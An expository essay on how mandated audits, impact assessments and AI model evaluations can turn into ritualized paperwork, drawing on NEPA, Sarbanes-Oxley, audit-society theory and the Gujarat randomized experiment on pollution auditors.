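# Ritualized compliance in mandated audits and what it predicts for AI evaluation

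## What mandated reviews are for, and when compliance becomes a ritual

A mandated review is any audit, assessment or evaluation that a law requires an organization to conduct or undergo. Legislatures in the United States have required such reviews for pipelines, highways, company accounts, government databases and, recently, artificial intelligence. The organization normally still makes the decision. An agency may still build the road and a company may still publish its accounts, but someone must examine the matter and record the result. The central question about these laws is whether the review changes what the organization does or only documents it.

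The amount of documentation does not show whether a review informed the decision. A study cited in the Associated Press article *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025) found that federal environmental reviews often total nearly 600 pages and take nearly five years. An agency could fill 600 pages because it was weighing a hard choice, or because it had already made the choice and wanted a record that would hold up in court.

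### Audits, impact assessments and evaluations

In an audit, a reviewer checks an organization's claims or conduct against a standard that must exist before the work starts. The reviewer then gives a definite opinion on, for example, whether a company's controls were effective on a given date.

In an impact assessment, an organization or its consultant predicts the effects of something the organization has not yet done, and usually compares them with the effects of an alternative. There is no pass mark. An excellent assessment can predict serious harm, and the organization may still be free to go ahead. The assessment needs to come before the decision, because afterward it can only justify a choice already made.

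In a model evaluation, testers run an AI model and measure what it does. A frontier evaluation tests one of the most capable models in existence and may cover dangerous capabilities, harmful behavior or the strength of the model's safeguards. A score has no consequence until somebody decides which score is too high. Developers commit to such limits in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which risks they test for and what they will do at given results.

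Real reviews mix these activities. An audit of an AI developer might consist mostly of checking whether the developer ran the evaluations it promised in its safety framework. Distinguishing the activities is still useful because each can become a ritual in a different way. An auditor may confirm that a policy exists without finding out whether anyone follows it. An assessor may write a forecast to fit a choice that managers had already made, and a tester may pick tests whose results could not affect the release.

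### Three older regimes

Three American regimes have run long enough for researchers to study their effects. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement of the foreseeable effects and the alternatives before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. If the scale of the effects is unclear, the agency starts with a shorter environmental assessment, which ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a full environmental impact statement. A record of decision follows the full statement. Agencies have one year for the assessment and two for the statement, according to the National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*. That guide covers the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026.

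Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each year, management must assess whether the company's internal control over financial reporting (the procedures that keep its accounts reliable) was effective at the end of the fiscal year. The company's outside auditor must then attest to that assessment, and both reports go into the annual report. Management cannot call the controls effective if they contain a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. The first auditing standard for this work, which appears in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), called for "reasonable assurance" that no such weakness existed, meaning high confidence but not certainty. Congress has since exempted many smaller companies from the auditor's attestation.

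Section 208 of the *E-Government Act of 2002* also requires federal agencies to conduct a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy information technology that handles data identifying members of the public. The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official must review the assessment, and the agency must publish it if practicable, with exceptions for security and sensitive information. *Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act of 2002* (Bolten, 2003), written by the director of the White House budget office, requires the assessment to state what the agency will collect and why, with whom it will share the data, what chance people have to refuse, and how it will keep the data secure. The official who approves the assessment must be someone other than the person buying the system or the person who conducted the assessment. A checklist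 is enough for simple, routine databases.

The same question now arises in AI law. Legislators have begun to require reviews of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, and Illinois has a law on auditing them. A developer could meet this kind of requirement by changing how it trains and releases its models, or by producing good paperwork for what it had already decided to do.

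### When compliance becomes a ritual

Ritualized compliance means carrying out the required steps of a review while losing sight of their purpose. The term applies only when the organization actually performs the steps. The worry is an old one. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) argued that the demands people place on audits fit poorly with what audits can do.

Applying the definition requires knowing what the review was for. The record is fairly clear that NEPA's drafters wanted an "action-forcing" mechanism that would make agencies act on the environmental policy Congress had declared. Suppose a highway agency settles on a route and then commissions an impact statement. The consultants describe four alternatives that nobody at the agency has considered or will consider, count the wetlands correctly, and answer every public comment. The agency then builds the road where it always meant to,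 so the statement has forced no action even though every step was completed.

People often confuse four other situations with ritualized compliance. Open non-compliance is the easiest to distinguish. If an agency buys a database without doing any privacy assessment, an inspector can tell from the missing file, whereas a ritualized review leaves a complete file.

An auditor commits fraud by knowingly reporting something false, such as readings that nobody took. Investigators can catch this with a back-check, an independent repeat of part of the auditor's work. A ritualized audit may well pass a back-check, because its figures can all be accurate and still have no bearing on the risk that led the legislature to require the audit.

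Capture of the reviewer is harder to distinguish from ritual because it can be one of ritual's causes. A captured reviewer has come to serve the organization under review. The danger is obvious when the organization chooses and pays its own reviewer, as companies do under section 404. Such a reviewer may understand what the review is for and soften the findings anyway. Ritual can occur without any motive to please the organization. An independent auditor with a secure income can spend months confirming that a company has a policy for every risk on a list and never ask whether the staff have read the policies. Changing who pays the auditor gives a legislature a remedy for capture, but it won't correct an auditor who is conscientiously testing the wrong thing.

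The hardest case to distinguish from a ritual is an honest review that confirms a sound decision. Suppose the highway agency had picked a good route, and its consultants searched seriously for a better one but found none. The road goes where the agency first proposed, and the file may look the same as the file from a ritual review. The difference is whether the agency would have moved the road if the consultants had found a serious problem. No document can prove this either way, but it helps to know whether the consultants started before the agency committed money, whether they could see the information they needed, and whether the agency has ever acted on an unwelcome finding.

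### Decision change and the routes to it

A review achieves decision change if the organization's conduct with the review in place (*Y*₁) differs from what it would have been without the review (*Y*₀). Nobody can observe both for a single organization at a single time, so researchers have to estimate the missing one from other evidence, such as similar organizations outside the law's reach, the same organization before the law, or an experiment that assigns different kinds of review at random.

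The privacy regime contains an unusual attempt to get around the problem. Bolten required each assessment to identify "what choices the agency made" as a result of performing it. The answers are worth reading, but the agency itself supplies both what it decided and what it would have decided without the assessment, and an official who has just finished an assessment has good reason to say it changed something.

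A review can lead to decision change by four routes:

- it stops a project;
- it modifies a project that then goes ahead;
- it prompts anticipatory change, a change the organization makes before the review begins because it expects one;
- it informs outsiders, who then act.

Stopping a project is the most visible way a review can change a decision, but it has the least legal support in these three regimes. The Congressional Research Service explains in *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, its summary of an earlier reform bill, that completing a NEPA review neither grants nor denies approval; separate laws generally govern the permits. An auditor who finds a material weakness reports it, and the company continues trading. A sponsor may also give up because the review took five years. The law changed that decision, but the content of the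 review did not, and a pointless review of the same length would have had the same effect.

Modification depends on whether the organization has real alternatives while it can still choose. For major systems, Bolten called for a fuller analysis of the alternatives and for the rationale behind the final design. By contrast, the 2026 permitting act narrows the alternatives considered in environmental review. Agencies must still consider taking no action, but any other alternative must now meet the private sponsor's goals as well as the project's purpose and need, according to the National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026). A sponsor who defines those goals narrowly may leave the agency with little to compare.

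Section 404 shows why anticipatory change is easy to miss. Management reports on the company's controls as of the last day of the fiscal year, so a company that discovers a material weakness in March and repairs it by December can report effective controls. If the prospect of the audit caused the repair, the law worked as Congress hoped, but the annual report shows only a clean result. An organization may also shrink or split a project in anticipation of review so that it falls below the threshold. This is a decision change by the definition above, but it does nothing for the people the law was meant to protect.

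The last route depends on people outside the organization's management. The 2004 auditing standard in the SEC notice described information about internal control as an "early warning" for those who could insist on improvements, including audit committees and regulators in industries such as banking. Investors and creditors read the reports too. This route works only if readers have some power to act on what they learn, and under NEPA much of that power lay with the courts. A neighbor or an environmental group could read an impact statement, find a gap and ask a judge to halt the project.

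The 2026 act takes most of that power away. According to Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026), it confirms that NEPA prescribes a procedure that ends in an informational document, and it bars courts from vacating or enjoining an approval because of a NEPA violation. A judge who finds a violation sends the matter back to the agency, which has up to 180 days to correct the error while work on the project can continue. Supporters expect faster building to bring cheaper electricity and lower emissions, as CBS News reported in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Opponents expect the act to reduce NEPA review to something close to a ritual. Before the vote, Sankar (2026) argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, written for the environmental law group Earthjustice, that NEPA would be virtually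 impossible to enforce without meaningful court remedies. That may be too strong, since outsiders can still comment, lobby and sue under other statutes. But the published research on NEPA's effects covers a period when courts could block approvals over violations, and its findings may not hold for the law as it now stands.

### Why a low rejection rate proves little

Critics of a review often point out, usually correctly, that it hardly ever stops anything. This carries less weight than it seems to, partly because a low rate of refusal is to be expected where the statute gives the reviewer no power to refuse.

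A review requirement's rejection rate can be the same whether it changes many projects or none. Suppose sponsors plan 100 projects. Because they expect a review, they drop 8 and redesign another 15 before filing. Reviewers receive 92 proposals, obtain changes to 12 that the sponsors had not already redesigned, and reject 1 more. The rejection rate is 1 in 92, about 1 percent, yet the law affected 36 of the 100 projects. Now suppose sponsors file 92 proposals as first designed, the reviewers request no changes, and the agency rejects one project that it would have dropped anyway because of its cost. The rejection rate is still 1 in 92, although the law had no effect on any of the projects.

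So we cannot tell from the failure rate alone whether a review is powerful or empty. The rate is more informative when combined with independent evidence about the proposals that got through. If back-checks find violations at plants that auditors had passed, a low failure rate suggests a defect in the audits. Anticipatory change happens out of sight, so defenders can conveniently claim it for any law whose visible results are poor. The claim is credible only when someone can produce traces of the change, such as dated drafts, budget records, or a difference in conduct between organizations that expected a review and similar ones that did not.

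## Theories of why checking turns into paperwork

The best-known explanation of how audits become paperwork comes from Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. He set it out in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, and developed it in *The Audit Society* (1997). Power wrote that Britain and North America had by then added medical, teaching, technology and many other audits to the old audit of company accounts, and he wanted to know why people kept asking for more. His answer begins with the fact that auditors usually cannot observe the quality of the work they have to vouch for.

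### From checking the work to checking the system

Audits start from distrust, because shareholders who do not run a company cannot tell whether its managers report honestly and want an outsider to check. Power argued in a 1994 book chapter that this arrangement then spread to British public services. Reformers gave public bodies more say over their own affairs but wanted to keep central control, and auditing let them delegate decisions while still demanding an account of the results. Maltby (2007) later criticized the chapter in *There is no such thing as audit society*.

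An auditor who spends a week at a hospital cannot judge whether the surgeons operate well, because results depend on how sick the patients were and some complications appear years later. But the auditor can find out whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing deaths, whether the review committee met every month, and whether someone signed the minutes. So the auditor examines the hospital's system for checking itself, which Power called the "control of control". This approach also lets auditors move easily between fields, since a committee's minutes look much the same in a hospital as in a bank.

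A system of this kind has to leave evidence, so organizations make themselves auditable by writing down targets, appointing people to track them and keeping records that an outsider can follow. The regulator wanted some of this, but organizations also start to favor activities that leave good records over those that don't. A training session produces an attendance sheet, while a senior nurse who quietly talks a doctor out of a mistake may leave no record.

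Power thought an audit could fail in two ways. In decoupling, the organization keeps the audit apart from the work. In a hospital, for example, a compliance office writes the documents while the surgeons carry on as before, so the public pays for an office that achieves little. In colonization, the auditor's categories shape the work, and staff start doing what the auditor can check. Colonization is more worrying for patients, because a hospital that organizes itself around its records could become worse at medicine while its audit results improve.

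In the 1994 chapter, Power argued that auditing survives scandals because the public expects far more assurance from an audit than the audit provides, and this gap suits the people in charge. Auditors can charge fees that match the high expectations, and regulators can appear to be supervising. Outsiders also rarely learn whether a particular audit succeeded, and when something does go wrong, they tend to ask for another audit.

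### Structure as ceremony

The idea of decoupling is older than Power's work. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organizations in the same field adopt similar departments, job titles and procedures because society regards them as the rational way to do things, rather than because they help coordinate the work, which was the usual explanation. A school district that employs certified teachers and follows a standard curriculum looks like a proper school district, and it gets money and students on that basis, whatever happens in the classroom. The district has nothing to gain from close inspection and could be embarrassed by it, so it has reason to avoid inspection, and everyone takes the teaching on good faith.

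Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in 2012. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy and doesn't follow it. In means-ends decoupling, the organization follows the policy, but the policy has little connection to the goal. Suppose a software company promises to train its engineers in security. If half of them never attend, the decoupling is policy-practice. If all of them attend and pass the quiz, but the company's software is as easy to break into as before, it is means-ends.

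Bromley and Powell thought that means-ends decoupling was becoming more common. According to Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, they expected it especially where the goal is vague, such as diversity or sustainability, and nobody is sure what would achieve it. Audits may contribute to the shift. An auditor who checks attendance can force the software company to train every engineer, so the policy is carried out, but the auditor has no similar way to make the training useful. Ritualized compliance is much closer to means-ends decoupling, since the organization does carry out the steps.

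### When courts accept the structure as proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, added the courts to this picture in her work on American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination without spelling out how an employer could show that it complied. Employers responded by setting up equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. Edelman calls this symbolic compliance, which means adopting visible structures that signal obedience to a law whether or not conduct changes. The structures may work well, but an employer benefits from the signal even if they don't.

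Edelman's most distinctive claim was that employers helped shape the law that governed them, because judges came to defer to their grievance procedures. At first judges only mentioned these procedures in their opinions. Later they treated them as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and in some cases they inferred from a procedure's existence that the employer had treated people fairly. In 2011 Edelman and colleagues tested the theory on a sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and reported that this deference had grown over time. Judges were more likely to defer when the case depended on something they could not observe directly. Power's hospital auditor is in a similar position and also relies on structures because the conduct is out of sight.

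Two 1998 Supreme Court decisions, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, show how much a structure can protect an employer. If a supervisor harasses an employee but does not fire, demote or similarly penalize her, the employer can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that she unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered. A complaint procedure is important evidence on both points. The legal scholar Ari Waldman has since applied Edelman's theory to privacy law.

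Symbolic compliance is harder to dislodge in Edelman's account than in Meyer and Rowan's. Meyer and Rowan's school district has to worry that someone will inspect its classrooms. An employer has much less to worry about once a judge has examined its grievance procedure and accepted it.

### Giving up on the goal

The word "ritualism" comes from Robert Merton's 1938 essay on how people respond to the goals their society promotes and the ways it approves of reaching them. Merton's ritualist has given up on the goal but still follows the rules. An example would be a clerk who no longer hopes for promotion but follows every procedure to the letter because it is safe to do so.

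John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite applied this to regulation in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), which drew on many years of research in nursing homes in Australia, England and the United States. They found homes and inspectors that followed the required procedures but lost sight of the residents those procedures were meant to serve. When something goes wrong in a heavily regulated home, the natural response is to write a more specific rule. The new rule requires more documentation, which leaves nurses less time for residents.

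Their comparison of American and Australian inspection found that ratings were more reliable in Australia, which had 31 broad standards, than in the United States, which had more than 500 federal standards, many of them very specific. This was surprising because one would expect precise standards to produce more consistent ratings. They argued that no inspector can seriously check 500 items, so different inspectors attend to different ones, whereas a team with 31 can discuss each with staff and residents and reach a considered view. If this is right, a legislature that adds more standards to prevent box-ticking will make it worse.

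### Where the predictions differ

These theories predict different things, though they overlap enough that people often cite them together as if each supported the rest. Suppose a law requires a chemical company to run a system for engineers to report near misses, with a yearly audit.

On Meyer and Rowan's theory, we should expect the reporting system to exist in company policy but seldom be used. An inspector who arrived unannounced and asked engineers when they last filed a report would discover this, and more such visits would help. If the problem is means-ends decoupling, the same inspector would find nothing wrong, because engineers file their reports on time and the company reviews them. Yet accidents happen at the same rate as before, and further visits would make the reports tidier without reducing accidents.

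Under colonization, the audit would change how the engineers work. They would report many small spills, because spills fit the form, and spend less time walking around the plant looking for problems that don't fit it. An investigator could detect this by comparing their work before and after the first audit. Under decoupling, in Power's sense, the comparison would show almost no difference.

Edelman's theory emphasizes the role of the company's lawyers. It predicts that the reporting system will take whatever form courts have accepted, and that it will change when a court rejects that form or starts asking about accidents, even if the auditor's instructions stay the same. The nursing-home research suggests instead that the number and detail of the rules matter, so replacing a long checklist with a few broad standards and a serious conversation about recent accidents should improve safety.

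What a legislature should do therefore depends on which theory applies. Surprise visits and back-checks work against a company that ignores its own policy, but they can do harm where staff already spend too much time producing evidence. A company can have several of these problems at once, and only accident data collected separately from the audit would show whether the reporting system achieves anything.

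### What the critics got right

Power's loose use of the term "audit" is the easiest part of his argument to criticize. He declined to define it because he thought what mattered was how people use the idea of audit, not what auditors actually do. Maltby responded with other examples of things called audits, including a personal trainer's audit of a client's muscles and a Scottish school project in which children audit their snacks. If these count, part of the audit explosion was a fashion for the word. Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, also criticized the lack of a clear definition, but their review was friendlier. They debated what Power meant by auditability and considered how auditing might play a more positive role than he generally allowed.

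The objection about evidence is more serious. Maltby accused Power of an "aversion to empirics" and pointed to a 2004 study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, which found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had, if anything, declined. Hood and his colleagues suggested that Power had selected on the dependent variable, meaning that he had picked cases because they showed the result he was trying to explain. Maltby noted that Power came close to recommending this in a 2003 article, where he wrote that researchers should concentrate on gathering evidence of auditing's negative consequences. A researcher who looks only for harm will find some, but will not learn how often audits help or have no effect.

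Hood's finding counts against the claim that audits were multiplying everywhere. It doesn't show whether existing audits turn into rituals, which is the part of Power's theory that matters most for mandated reviews.

Maltby's history gives reason to doubt Power's view of the company audit as the model for all other audits, with distrust built into it. The English Exchequer ran audits in the twelfth century, long before limited companies existed. In the mid-nineteenth century, the cotton companies of Oldham had many small shareholders and used ordinary shareholders as auditors. Investors relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers published. Audits mattered less after larger investors bought out the small ones, because the larger investors preferred inside knowledge and financial controls. This suggests that an audit's usefulness depends a good deal on who wants its findings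 and who can read them.

She also offered a modern counterexample. In 1997 an Ernst & Young audit for Nike disclosed lethal dangers to workers in Vietnam. Nike had chosen and paid the auditor, an arrangement known as an auditee-pays audit, so on Power's account we might have expected comforting paperwork. This case shows that such audits can find serious problems, though not that they usually work.

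Maltby concluded that the complaints about audit come from professionals who resent having to account for themselves. That may be true of some of Power's admirers, but it has no bearing on whether the audits are any good. Her paper is also preliminary and deals mainly with a single chapter, so the objections about definition and evidence are stronger than the speculation about motives.

### Power's replies and the audit trail

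In a 2000 essay subtitled "Second Thoughts", Power accepted that many of his claims needed more empirical support and that researchers still had to show that the audit explosion had happened outside Britain too. He added that the argument could apply to other kinds of monitoring even if the word "audit" went out of use. Extending the argument this way is reasonable, but it makes the definition even looser.

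Power later tried to explain how audits take hold inside an organization through the audit trail, the chain of records that connects a figure in a report to the original documents. In his model, staff first create simple records of what they do, and the organization then combines these into an account of its performance. Repeating this gradually changes how the staff think. At first they comply because they must, and they openly criticize the records as crude. Later they want to improve the records and no longer talk of abolishing them. Eventually they treat the records as plain facts about their work and extend the method to new areas without being told to.

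Power illustrates this with a story he calls "stylized but not entirely fictional". A university researcher receives an email from a chief executive saying that her published work helped him improve his company's management. She is pleased and thinks little more about it. Then her university has to report on the effects of its research outside academia, and her dean wants the email as evidence. She considers the exercise crude but writes the case study. It gets the highest score, the dean congratulates her, and colleagues start asking her for advice. Eventually she solicits such emails and helps others do the same.

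The researcher begins as a skeptic and ends up volunteering material for inspection, which does not fit Meyer and Rowan's theory that organizations try to keep inspectors out. The model also includes conditions that speed up or slow down this change. Airline pilots accept checklists readily, because pilots usually design them and use them to fly the plane. A bank that has to prove it has a good "culture" faces an unfamiliar demand, and its staff are more likely to tick the boxes and carry on as before. Frequent record-keeping changes people faster than an occasional exercise does. Fear of blame also encourages paperwork. For example, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies and their advisers documented their controls in far more detail than the law required.

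Power's later work is also less pessimistic about the result. He now argues that an organization cannot pursue a value such as sustainability or good internal control until someone turns it into routines and records. This translation will leave something out and may distort the value, but without it the value may get no attention at all. His example is again Sarbanes-Oxley. Companies responded to it by checking boxes, but over time this made internal controls visible to people who had previously ignored them.

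In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) lists three weaknesses that critics had found in the original theory: its concentration on Britain, its selection of cases and its lack of a mechanism. He presents the audit-trail model as an answer. The model addresses the complaint about mechanism well, but it does much less about the selection of cases, because it contains no new data and its main illustration is partly made up. Power offers testable propositions, for example that fear of censure leads people to elaborate their records. He also admits that the strongest version of the model implies that staff lose their critical judgment altogether, which is unlikely.

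### An accurate test that changes nothing

All these theories involve some weakness in the checking: the auditor can't see the work, or the judge accepts a policy in place of conduct. But a review can also fail to change a decision when the checking is good and everyone understands the result, as in the following invented example.

A developer is deciding whether to release an AI model. Releasing it would gain the developer 100, but a dangerous model would cause harm of 1,000. Before testing, the chance that the model is dangerous is 5 percent. A test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones.

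Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 safe models. Of the 135 flagged models, 40 would be dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous (40/135 = 0.296) and an expected harm of 296. A model that passes has about a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous (10/865) and an expected harm of 12.

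What the developer does with this information depends on how much of the harm it would have to bear.

| What the developer knows | Bears all the harm | Bears a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 − 50 = 50, release | 100 − 5 = 95, release |
| Model passes | 100 − 12 = 88, release | 100 − 1 = 99, release |
| Test flags the model | 100 − 296 = −196, hold back | 100 − 30 = 70, release |

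The test is well worth having for a developer that bears all the harm. Of the 1,000 models, it holds back 135, giving up gains of 13,500 and avoiding harm of 40,000. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm releases every model, including all 50 dangerous ones. Even if it runs the test carefully and publishes the results in full, it makes the same decisions as it would without the test.

A better test would not help. Even if a flag proved that a model was dangerous, the developer's share of the harm would be 100, which only equals its gain from release, so it would have no reason to prefer holding the model back. A larger share of the harm would make a difference. With the original test, the developer holds back a flagged model once it bears more than about 34 percent of the harm (100/296). A penalty of more than about 70 for releasing a flagged model would have the same effect.

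The penalty also gives the developer a reason to interfere with the test. Under the original arrangement it had no reason to fear a flag, but now it would prefer a tester who raises fewer of them. The Gujarat experiment addressed this problem by changing who assigned and paid pollution auditors.

The example leaves out real developers' consciences and reputations. Publishing the result might also raise the developer's share of the harm, if customers or courts acted on it. But the arithmetic helps distinguish two problems that are easy to confuse. Power's hospital auditor needs better ways to observe quality, while the tester in the invented example already has a useful measurement, but the person who decides has too little to lose.

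### How often it happens

These theories don't establish how often mandated reviews become rituals, because scholars built them largely from cases where something had gone wrong. Such cases can show that a process is possible, but not that it is common. If a researcher documents 30 ritualized audits, the total number of audits could be 40 or 4,000.

The theories can also fit almost any outcome after the fact. If a hospital's work stays the same after an audit, a supporter of Power can call it decoupling. If the work changes, the supporter can call it colonization or, since the later papers, an audit adding value. To find out which is right, a researcher has to choose the hospital before knowing how its audit turned out, and say in advance what each would look like there.

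## A randomized experiment on how auditors are chosen and paid

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on legally required pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers ran it with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A lottery decided which industrial plants kept the usual arrangement, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and which were given an auditor they could neither choose nor pay. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute later differences between the two groups to the change in the audits.

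### A market in favorable reports

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because the board's inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Most plants covered by the experiment's rules had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the board. A plant that submitted no report risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

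Before the experiment began, the board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules against cheating looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed an inaccurate report.

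Audit prices were also so low that some auditors were almost certainly reporting readings they had never taken. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants that reported a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000.

The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal look. Manufacturers then sued to end the scheme, complaining that the board did nothing with the audits, but lost in 2010. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the High Court kept the audits and ordered the board to use the data instead of letting it "collect dust in the archives of the office".

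### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The lottery assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit and left the other 240 with the usual one.

The reform had three parts in 2009, its first year. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained. They also sent staff from independent engineering colleges to back-check a random fifth of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew their readings could be checked, but not where or when.

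In 2010 the team added pay for accuracy. They calculated how much each auditor's readings differed, on average, from the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

The reform paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the usual price, but the researchers estimated that taking readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more. Some auditors therefore earned less by doing the job properly, at least until the bonus arrived.

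Duflo and colleagues designed the parts of the treatment to support one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. Back-checks alone would do little if a lenient auditor could still expect the plant to hire him again. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

### How back-checks exposed false reports

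The back-checkers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points in the plant and by the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. A single mismatch proves little, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. But if auditors report honestly, their readings should be above the back-check about as often as below it. If their readings are lower on average over hundreds of pairs, daily variation can't explain the difference.

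To measure the usual system, the team also sent back-checkers to plants outside the reform near the end of the second year. Those plants' auditors had not been told to expect back-checks, and the team did not give the results to the board or use them to set pay. The comparison covers about 1,100 pairs of readings, split almost evenly between the two groups.

| Share of pollution readings | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
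|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Just under the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |
| Just under the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The figures for reformed audits are approximate because they add the reform's estimated effects to the averages for the usual audits. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

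The bunching is clearest in the readings for airborne particles from boilers. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the particle limit, with 73 percent just under it. Back-checkers found 19 percent just under the limit and 59 percent above it.

Auditors apparently wrote down figures that would pass without attracting attention. Bunching alone does not prove this, since plants might clean up just enough to pass in order to save money, or officials might have set the limit where most plants could barely meet it. But in either case the back-checks would have bunched too, and they did not. Auditors even made up passing figures for some very clean plants, probably because this was cheaper than documenting excellent ones.

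Advance notice is another innocent explanation for the 29-point gap, but it can't account for much of it. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, whereas the back-checkers came unannounced, so some of the gap could have arisen even if auditors reported honestly. But plants in the reformed group also knew the dates, and they had more reason to run their controls for the audit because their auditors were more likely to report what they found. The gap in that group was still only about 5 points.

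The reform changed how the same firms reported, so it did not work only by attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues used firms that worked under both to compare each auditor with itself over the two years, and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance in a reformed audit. This is strong evidence that much of the false reporting was caused by the auditors' incentives, which depended on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone might repeat their work.

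The experiment mostly uncovered fraud by captured auditors rather than ritualized compliance. The auditors were supposed to measure the pollution that the law was meant to limit, and many did not. We cannot tell from the results whether the reform would help against ritualized compliance. Back-checks also require something that a second person can measure again. The board's formal review of reports it did not believe was closer to a ritual, but the experiment did not directly change that review.

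### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). That is a substantial change in a place this polluted. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per liter and the standard deviation was 203, so a fifth of a standard deviation is more than the limit.

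The improvement came mainly from a fall in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the usual group also raise the overall estimate, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because other samples from the same plants were also very dirty.

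The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution but stayed over the limit, while plants slightly over it seem to have polluted as much as before.

This makes sense given how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when the reading was above ten times the limit. A very dirty plant therefore risked much more from an accurate report than a plant just over the limit did.

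Because plants were assigned by lottery, we can conclude that the reform as a whole reduced pollution. It is a good inference, but still an inference, that plants responded because they feared truthful reports. Auditors also had to recommend pollution controls, so those who really visited might have given better advice, and some plants may have mistaken the back-checkers for extra inspectors. But only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. Fear of the board would explain this, while it is hard to see why better advice would help only those plants.

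The plants had some reason to fear the board, which had disconnected the utilities of about 10 percent of them in the year before the study. The board had usually ignored audit reports, but it did punish violations it believed had occurred, and the court's 2010 order may have made plants expect it to take the audits more seriously. The order applied to both groups, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

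The reform gave the board better information, but the board already had the power to act and some willingness to use it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about places where the regulator would not act. There, an honest audit could have as little effect as the accurate test in the earlier example of a developer that bears only a tenth of the harm.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive", partly because they counted only the equipment cost of reducing pollution.

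### Which part of the reform did the work

The plants in the reformed group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks. The researchers had too few plants to test each part on its own.

The evidence on pay for accuracy is weaker because the bonus began a year late, in 2010. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants had been falling over 2009, but when the bonus began, it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend. Nothing similar happened in the usual group. This suggests that auditors were still under-reporting pollution in the first year. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

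The threat of a back-check also seems to have mattered on its own. During the final round, auditors in the usual group began reporting more accurately after a back-checker had visited one of their plants, probably because they realized they could now be caught. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The experiment therefore doesn't show how a law that adopted only one part, such as a central pool for fees, would work. The United States took another approach in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect accounting firms but left companies to choose and pay their auditors.

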